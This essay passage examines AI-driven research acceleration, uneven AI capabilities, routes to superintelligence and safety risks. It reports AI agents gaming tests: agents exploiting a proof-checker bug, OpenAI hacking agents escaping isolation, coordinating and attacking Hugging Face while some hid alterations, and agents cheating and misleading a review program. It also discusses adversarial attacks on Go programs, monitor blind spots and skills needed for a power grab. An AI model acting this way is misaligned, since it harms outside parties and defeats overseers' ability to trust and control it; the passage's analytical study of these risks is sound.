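Search works less well without such a score. Suppose a reviewer approves every good idea but also 10% of the bad ones. If one idea in 20 is good, only about a third of the approved ideas will be good. Someone still has to find out which ones, and in AI research this can require an expensive training run for each approved idea. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about chess programs, which win by quickly discarding most possible moves because examining them all would take far too long. Researchers use their judgment to discard most possible experiments in the same way.

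Using several different models can widen the search for ideas. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik et al., 2026) asked models for as many distinct answers as possible to 155 open-ended scientific questions. Models had different strengths, and teams of them produced more ideas than any single model. But an idea needed a coherence score of only 15 out of 100 from an AI judge to count, and nobody carried out the proposed experiments. The models are also old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study is good evidence that mixed teams can produce more ideas, but it doesn't show that they can pick the best ones.

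The supply of easy improvements may also run out. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps someone pick apples. The robot can clear the low branches quickly, but it may not keep up that pace on the rest of the tree.

Companies can also reorganise research around AI's strengths. In Coey's model, if work is easy to hand over, each step goes to whoever does it better, so a person can take over a step the AI does badly. Handovers are harder when several steps depend on the same background knowledge. For example, someone who only chooses the next experiment may first have to read everything the AI has done.

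Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from small improvements and that setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. AI could therefore speed up research a great deal without acquiring good judgment. Amdahl's law supports this, but it also means that the share of work left to people limits the speed-up. If people did 9% of the work, the speed-up could approach 11-fold, and if they did 1%, it could approach 100-fold. Research would then stay at the new pace unless the human share kept shrinking or people became better at directing AI.

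Some of the remaining human work may move to AI. For example, Anthropic has Claude check proposed changes to its code. In a retrospective test, these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website, so they are useful alongside human review but would be a poor replacement for it.

For a time, people can do whatever AI does badly. A researcher who spends half a day a month directing each project can direct about 40. Beyond that, the company has to hire more researchers or accept less careful direction. Leading AI companies have been increasing their staff two- to threefold a year, which can't continue for long. Research can therefore speed up a lot with human help, but an intelligence explosion would soon produce more work than people could direct.

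### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

An intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating, which is more than a permanent increase in the speed of research. Each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to produce the next improvement sooner, even though good ideas become harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this feedback has to be.

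They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Their main condition for acceleration that sustains itself, without more staff or computing power, is

(efficiency gained from research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

Efficiency here means algorithmic efficiency. If it triples, developers can train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power.

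Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first term at 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they estimate that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The product then exceeds 1 only if each point raises research productivity by at least 15%. In that case, 7 points would roughly triple productivity, which would triple efficiency again.

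No one has measured well how much more capable AI raises research productivity. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If the earlier model gave researchers no speed-up and the later one gave them a fourfold speed-up, each point raised research productivity by about 9%. A threefold gain in efficiency would then raise productivity by a factor of only about 1.9, and the next gains would be smaller still. Feedback of this strength would make progress faster, but it wouldn't sustain an acceleration by itself.

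The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's poll of its staff and is probably too high. It also measures what AI adds to people's work, but research also needs computing power. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same range.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the first 12 points had made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last four had raised that to 4 times, each of the last four would have raised productivity by about 28%, well above the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is probably getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

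The feedback depends only on the skills that AI research needs, so an AI could start an acceleration while still worse than an average person at handling objects or getting along with colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues expect that a near-term acceleration would more likely be narrow, with rapid progress in programming, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, and much slower progress elsewhere.

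If AI speeds up only part of AI development, the acceleration might soon stall. For example, if two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one, it can at most double overall efficiency. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computing power instead of working time. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with parts of the process where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

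Progress that starts out narrow might also broaden. An AI that was good only at improving models' test scores could discover a more efficient way for models to learn, perhaps one that let them keep learning after release. Other skills could then improve quickly, even though the original system had been poor at them.

### Routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate at the same time. They don't say which gaps in a system's skills would block each route, but their descriptions suggest some likely ones:

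| Route | How it would work | A weakness that could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, larger models and more data | Skills for which good data and feedback remain scarce |
| New methods | Researchers replace or extend today's way of building AI | Poor judgment about untested ideas |
| Groups of AGIs | Many systems divide up work and cooperate | Blind spots that every copy shares |
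| Recursive improvement | AI helps to build better AI | Failure to recognise which changes are improvements |

Groups of AI models are a good way around limited time and attention, but copies of the same model share its blind spots. Genewein and colleagues write that today's groups gain mostly from working in parallel and that their specialisation is often superficial. They leave open whether groups of nearly identical models can achieve what a varied team of people can.

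AI can contribute to recursive improvement in several ways. It can write better code, design better chips, produce data that helps train its successors, or divide work among specialists and use the resources this saves for further improvement. An AI with poor ideas about model design could still help by producing worked solutions to problems whose answers a program can check.

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible obstacles to progress toward superintelligence. Shortages of money, energy and chips would slow progress even if AI had no weak skills, and so would a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. The other obstacles depend more on what AI can do.

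Research becomes harder as a field matures. Computer chips have improved at a fairly steady rate for decades, but sustaining that rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues think AI could offset this growing difficulty. They estimate that the effective computing power available to AI grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months at little extra cost. This would fully substitute for hiring more people only if the artificial researchers could do the whole job. If people still had to do 10% of it, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up from an 18-fold increase in AI labour to 6.7 times.

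Evaluation is another obstacle, because developers can't reliably improve a skill without measuring it, and measuring becomes harder once no person can judge the answers. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which an agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one and still get credit. Other agents copied the trick. A self-improving system with a faulty test could likewise spend its effort raising its score without improving the skill being tested.

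A more speculative obstacle is what the group calls the abstraction barrier. Current models learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words, and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. The group doubts that a model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity. But nobody has run that experiment, and very few people could have discovered relativity either. If the barrier exists, it would do more to delay superintelligence than to keep AI below the average person, because AI would have to develop new concepts by observing and experimenting on the physical world, and its progress would be limited by how fast experiments can be run.

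The remaining obstacles are a shortage of good training data and the possibility that today's kind of neural network can't lead to AGI. Genewein and colleagues think simulations and AI-generated data could ease the shortage. This approach is most plausible for easily checked skills, which AI is often good at already.

### The gaps that would cost the most time

How much a missing skill slows progress depends on how much of the research requires it and how easily people or other methods can make up for it. Poor judgment about which research to do and what the results mean would probably slow progress the most.

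Consider a laboratory that spends 70% of its research time on engineering, 15% on such judgments and 15% waiting for experiments to run. These shares are only an illustration. Assume again that AI works 50 times as fast as people:

| What AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| Engineering | 3.2 |
| Engineering and judgment | 6.0 |
| Engineering and judgment, choosing well enough to halve the time spent on experiments | 10.9 |

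Infinitely fast engineering would raise the first figure only to 3.3. Good judgment removes a human bottleneck and also avoids wasted experiments. The second benefit could be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model.

Judgment also affects everything that follows from a decision. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, gives the example of a programmer who plans twice as many steps as necessary and takes twice as long over each one, so the project takes four times as long. The differences multiply further on larger projects, which have plans inside plans. The essay leaves open whether a superintelligent researcher would speed up AI development by a factor of three or a thousand. That depends on whether people are missing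 breakthroughs that the existing evidence would support, or are mostly waiting for new experiments.

An inability to learn permanently would probably delay AI research less. An agent can keep notes during a project, and developers can train the next model on records of earlier models' work. With a new model every few months, lessons from one project could reach later ones fairly quickly. The weakness would matter more in the many workplaces whose records never reach an AI developer. Superintelligence has to cover virtually all cognitive tasks, so poor long-term memory could delay it even after AI research had become very fast.

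Weak physical skills would have little direct effect on software research. They would matter more if progress came to depend on more chips. An AI that designed a much better chip would still need a factory to make it, and people would have to build that factory until robots could do the work.

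## Whether the flaws of early systems make the path safer or more dangerous

An AI that can't choose good experiments or build its own chip factories needs people for both, and people can refuse. The weaknesses that slow AI down could make it easier to control. But an AI can do serious harm without being good at everything, and one that is brilliant at hacking but poor at judging when to stop could be more dangerous than one with average skills.

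Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, argue that uneven skills could make a system either safer or more dangerous. They think a very jagged system may be a specialist that can't carry out a complicated plan across several fields by itself. People would have to fill the gaps, which would probably mean more human oversight. Such a system is arguably less likely to escape human control than one whose skills are even.

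This argument works only if the two systems are about equally good at their best skills. A system far above people in everything would have a J of 0 but would be very hard to stop. The argument also assumes that the people who fill the gaps mean well. An AI that can write malicious software but can't choose a victim does little harm unless a criminal chooses one for it.

### Skill without judgement

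Morris and colleagues call the opposite danger the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant in Jewish legend that follows orders too literally. An AI might be superhuman at programming or science but lack the common sense to use those skills safely. If someone asked it to free up space on a company's servers, it might delete the only backups without making a technical mistake. A weaker program would have needed help from an engineer, who would have objected.

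Jagged systems may also make mistakes that nobody checks for. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see a system's strongest skills may overestimate its weakest ones. For example, someone who has watched an AI solve a hard mathematics problem may not check whether it has copied an address correctly.

They therefore want developers to track a system's weakest skills as well as its strongest. Companies' safety frameworks mostly focus on particular dangerous skills, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. But a catastrophic attack usually takes several skills at once, so improvement in a system's weakest skills may be an early warning that it is becoming able to combine the skills an attack requires.

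Suppose an attack has five steps, and an AI succeeds at four of them 95% of the time and at the fifth 5% of the time. The whole attack succeeds about 4% of the time. If its success rate on the fifth step rises to 80%, the whole attack succeeds about 65% of the time, even though the AI is no better at the other four steps. Developers who tested only its strongest skills would see no change.

Nobody has yet tested how well the floor predicts danger, and Morris and colleagues call for research on how jaggedness relates to real risks. The floor could rise because a system improved at a harmless skill, such as drawing, and some dangerous skills could emerge while the floor is still low. For example, a system that suddenly became better at finding software flaws could threaten power grids or banks before anyone had strengthened their defences.

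### Different dangers need different skills

If AI can gain dangerous skills before it matches people at everything, that match may be the wrong milestone to watch for. Each change people worry about requires its own set of skills, and a missing skill is reassuring only if AI needs it for that change and can't find a substitute.

| Change | What AI would probably need | What it might still lack |
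|---|---|---|
| Much faster AI research | Programming, running experiments and some way to recognise good results | Physical skills, tact |
| An attempt to take power | Planning, memory between sessions and a way to influence events, such as hacking | Most everyday and professional skills |
| Large economic change | Enough skills to do many jobs cheaply | The skills that the remaining jobs require |

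AI might also compensate for a weakness that would stop a person, as chess programs did when they made up for poorer judgement by calculating more. An AI that tried to take power might need to remember its plans between sessions, but the software around the model could store them.

AI that matched people at everything might not bring about these changes either. A system that was no better than one human researcher in any respect, including speed and cost, would help a laboratory about as much as one more researcher. A dramatic acceleration would have to come from the ways AI was already better than people, such as being easy to copy.

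Unevenness may make economic change more gradual. Morris and colleagues suggest that systems with very uneven abilities will tend to work alongside people, who would still be needed for whatever the AI does badly. A more even system might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than human workers, and then replace them quickly. But an AI that could do 80% of jobs and none of the other 20% would still cause enormous upheaval.

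Separate thresholds are hard to set because nobody knows exactly which skills each danger requires. The table is partly guesswork, and someone who waits for AI to acquire a particular skill may be waiting for the wrong one. "Human level" is at least easy to explain to a government. Under the floor rule, it also works as a late deadline, because once an AI meets it, nobody can count on a missing human skill for safety.

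### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could hack, in an environment meant to isolate them from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

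Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. It was also unnecessary, because the agents had already found a way to pass but wrongly assumed that a further check would catch them.

The agents had great technical skill and poor respect for limits, but this case only partly fits the Golem Problem. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway, so they understood the limit but gave it too little weight. A capability profile wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't measure what a system will choose to do.

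The incident is also evidence against relying on a single agent's inability to carry out long plans. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached separately. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the group. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective solutions than single agents but kept less closely to what people intended.

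Only a small percentage of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the attack, although that was more than half of those that had found the others. The incident doesn't show that the agents wanted power or that uneven skills caused the attack. An AI with perfectly even skills might have done the same if its training had rewarded passing tests by any means.

The evidence also has gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They didn't establish what in the agents' training caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to find out whether particular training runs caused it and whether a company's planned fixes would remove the cause.

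An optimist could say that the system failed visibly, and that OpenAI and others can now learn from it. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" but added that it might be the last. More capable agents might hide what they are doing. Some agents in this case had already tried, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small alterations the agents had made.

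Failures are also much less useful if they become visible only after the harm. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models and found that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether serious flaws disappear once AI is far enough above the human level. Go programs have been much better than the best people for years, and in every game they face an opponent trying to beat them.

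Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an AI opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They could see the response of KataGo's neural network to any position, but not the network's internal settings. Their AI won 97% of its games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment, KataGo still lost 72% of the time.

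The adversary played Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

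People had used KataGo since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. A mistake that matters in one ordinary game in 100,000 hardly affects a program's rating, but an opponent who knows how to produce the right position can cause it repeatedly. A superhuman system can therefore have a serious weakness that years of normal use don't reveal.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence further and tried two others:

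| Defence | Against attacks already known | Against newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Train on positions from the known attack | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 92% of games to a variant of the ring attack and 91% to a different trick |
| Alternate nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few percent of games | Lost 90% to one adversary, or 42% when the program searched much more, and 81% to another |
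| Replace the type of neural network | Lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary | Lost 78% |

The attacks on the first two defences used at most 26% of the computing power that had gone into the programs they beat. The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program searched eight times as many positions. But most of the successful attacks were still versions of the ring trick, which people can easily avoid once someone explains it.

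Tseng and colleagues see some grounds for hope, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. In the alternating rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Faster ways to find attacks might therefore let developers train a program against so many that few remained to be found.

A Go program also lacks some defences that a general AI might have. KataGo can't read an explanation of the ring trick, and it doesn't learn from a lost game before starting the next one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained language models against attackers that kept adapting to them, and the models became steadily better at resisting malicious instructions in tests they hadn't trained on. These results are encouraging, but a fixed test is easier to pass than an attacker trained against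 the finished model, and attackers of that kind defeated the Go defences.

Flaws like KataGo's could help people stop a superhuman AI that had gone wrong, if they found one in time. But the same kind of flaw could let a criminal get past an AI guarding a bank, or let one AI fool another assigned to monitor it.

### Whether flaws pass to successors

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) points out that AI systems already help to build the next ones. An undetected flaw in one model might therefore persist in later models. The model might write faulty training data for its successor or fail to notice a fault that the two share.

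This isn't inevitable, because developers also correct old faults. Anthropic studied biased reasoning after its own incidents and found that it decreased over successive released models. It tentatively attributes the decrease to better training, though it couldn't identify a single cause of the incidents.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors could build up even if no AI attempts sabotage. In the plan it considers, each generation of AI does much of the research needed to align the next. That research ends in an overall judgement of whether the new system is safe to use. If the judgement is too optimistic, a flawed system joins the research team and helps to assess its successor.

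The group worries most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge wrongly. One is predicting from a model's behaviour in tests how it will act when much more is at stake. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments corrected them. With a powerful AI, people might discover their mistake only when it causes a disaster.

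People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. If reviewers reward work that looks right, training removes the errors they notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a batch of research has 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Five obvious and 45 subtle errors remain, so the work looks much more reliable than it is.

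Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. Suppose a company runs three safety checks, each of which misses a dangerous system 10% of the time. If the checks fail independently, all three will miss it once in 1,000 times. If they all rely on a model with the same blind spot, all three could miss it once in ten times, and a company that assumed they were independent would underestimate the chance of a miss by a factor of 100.

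These problems affect engineering less because its results are easier to check than those of strategy or ethics, where people often disagree about what a good outcome would be. METR found that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, which is a small sign that AI's skill at such work may already be behind its skill at engineering. If AI companies automate engineering first, they could build much more powerful systems before AI can help decide how to use them.

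### Ten faults that AI could help to fix

There is also evidence that AI can speed up safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattering agreement with users, and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them for up to 48 hours. Each attempt was limited to about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents could see their scores on three to five tests but not the questions, and they couldn't train the small model to imitate a stronger one. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

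The agents reduced all ten faults. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods developed against only one test did not generalise, so the agents needed several.

The study also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the tests, AI searches for promising methods, and people refine what it finds.

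A weaker model can reduce a stronger model's known faults. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve the behaviour of an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its safety training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison favours Sonnet, however, because it chose training data to raise the score on the same kind of audit that produced these figures.

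A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts to misbehave still tend to show in its written reasoning. But the monitor also ran on Opus 4.8, so it may have had some of the same blind spots as the agents.

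The results are good evidence that AI can reduce a fault once people have defined it and built reliable tests for it. They provide much less evidence about the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues, such as whether the tests cover the right faults. An AI can't improve its score on a test that nobody has written, and some faults may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written one.

Some faults may also appear only after an agent has been working for days, as the Hugging Face attack did. In 48 hours, an AI researcher can run 96 half-hour experiments in a row but only one two-day experiment. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training AI to predict which safety experiments will succeed, so that researchers can reserve the long runs for the most promising ones.
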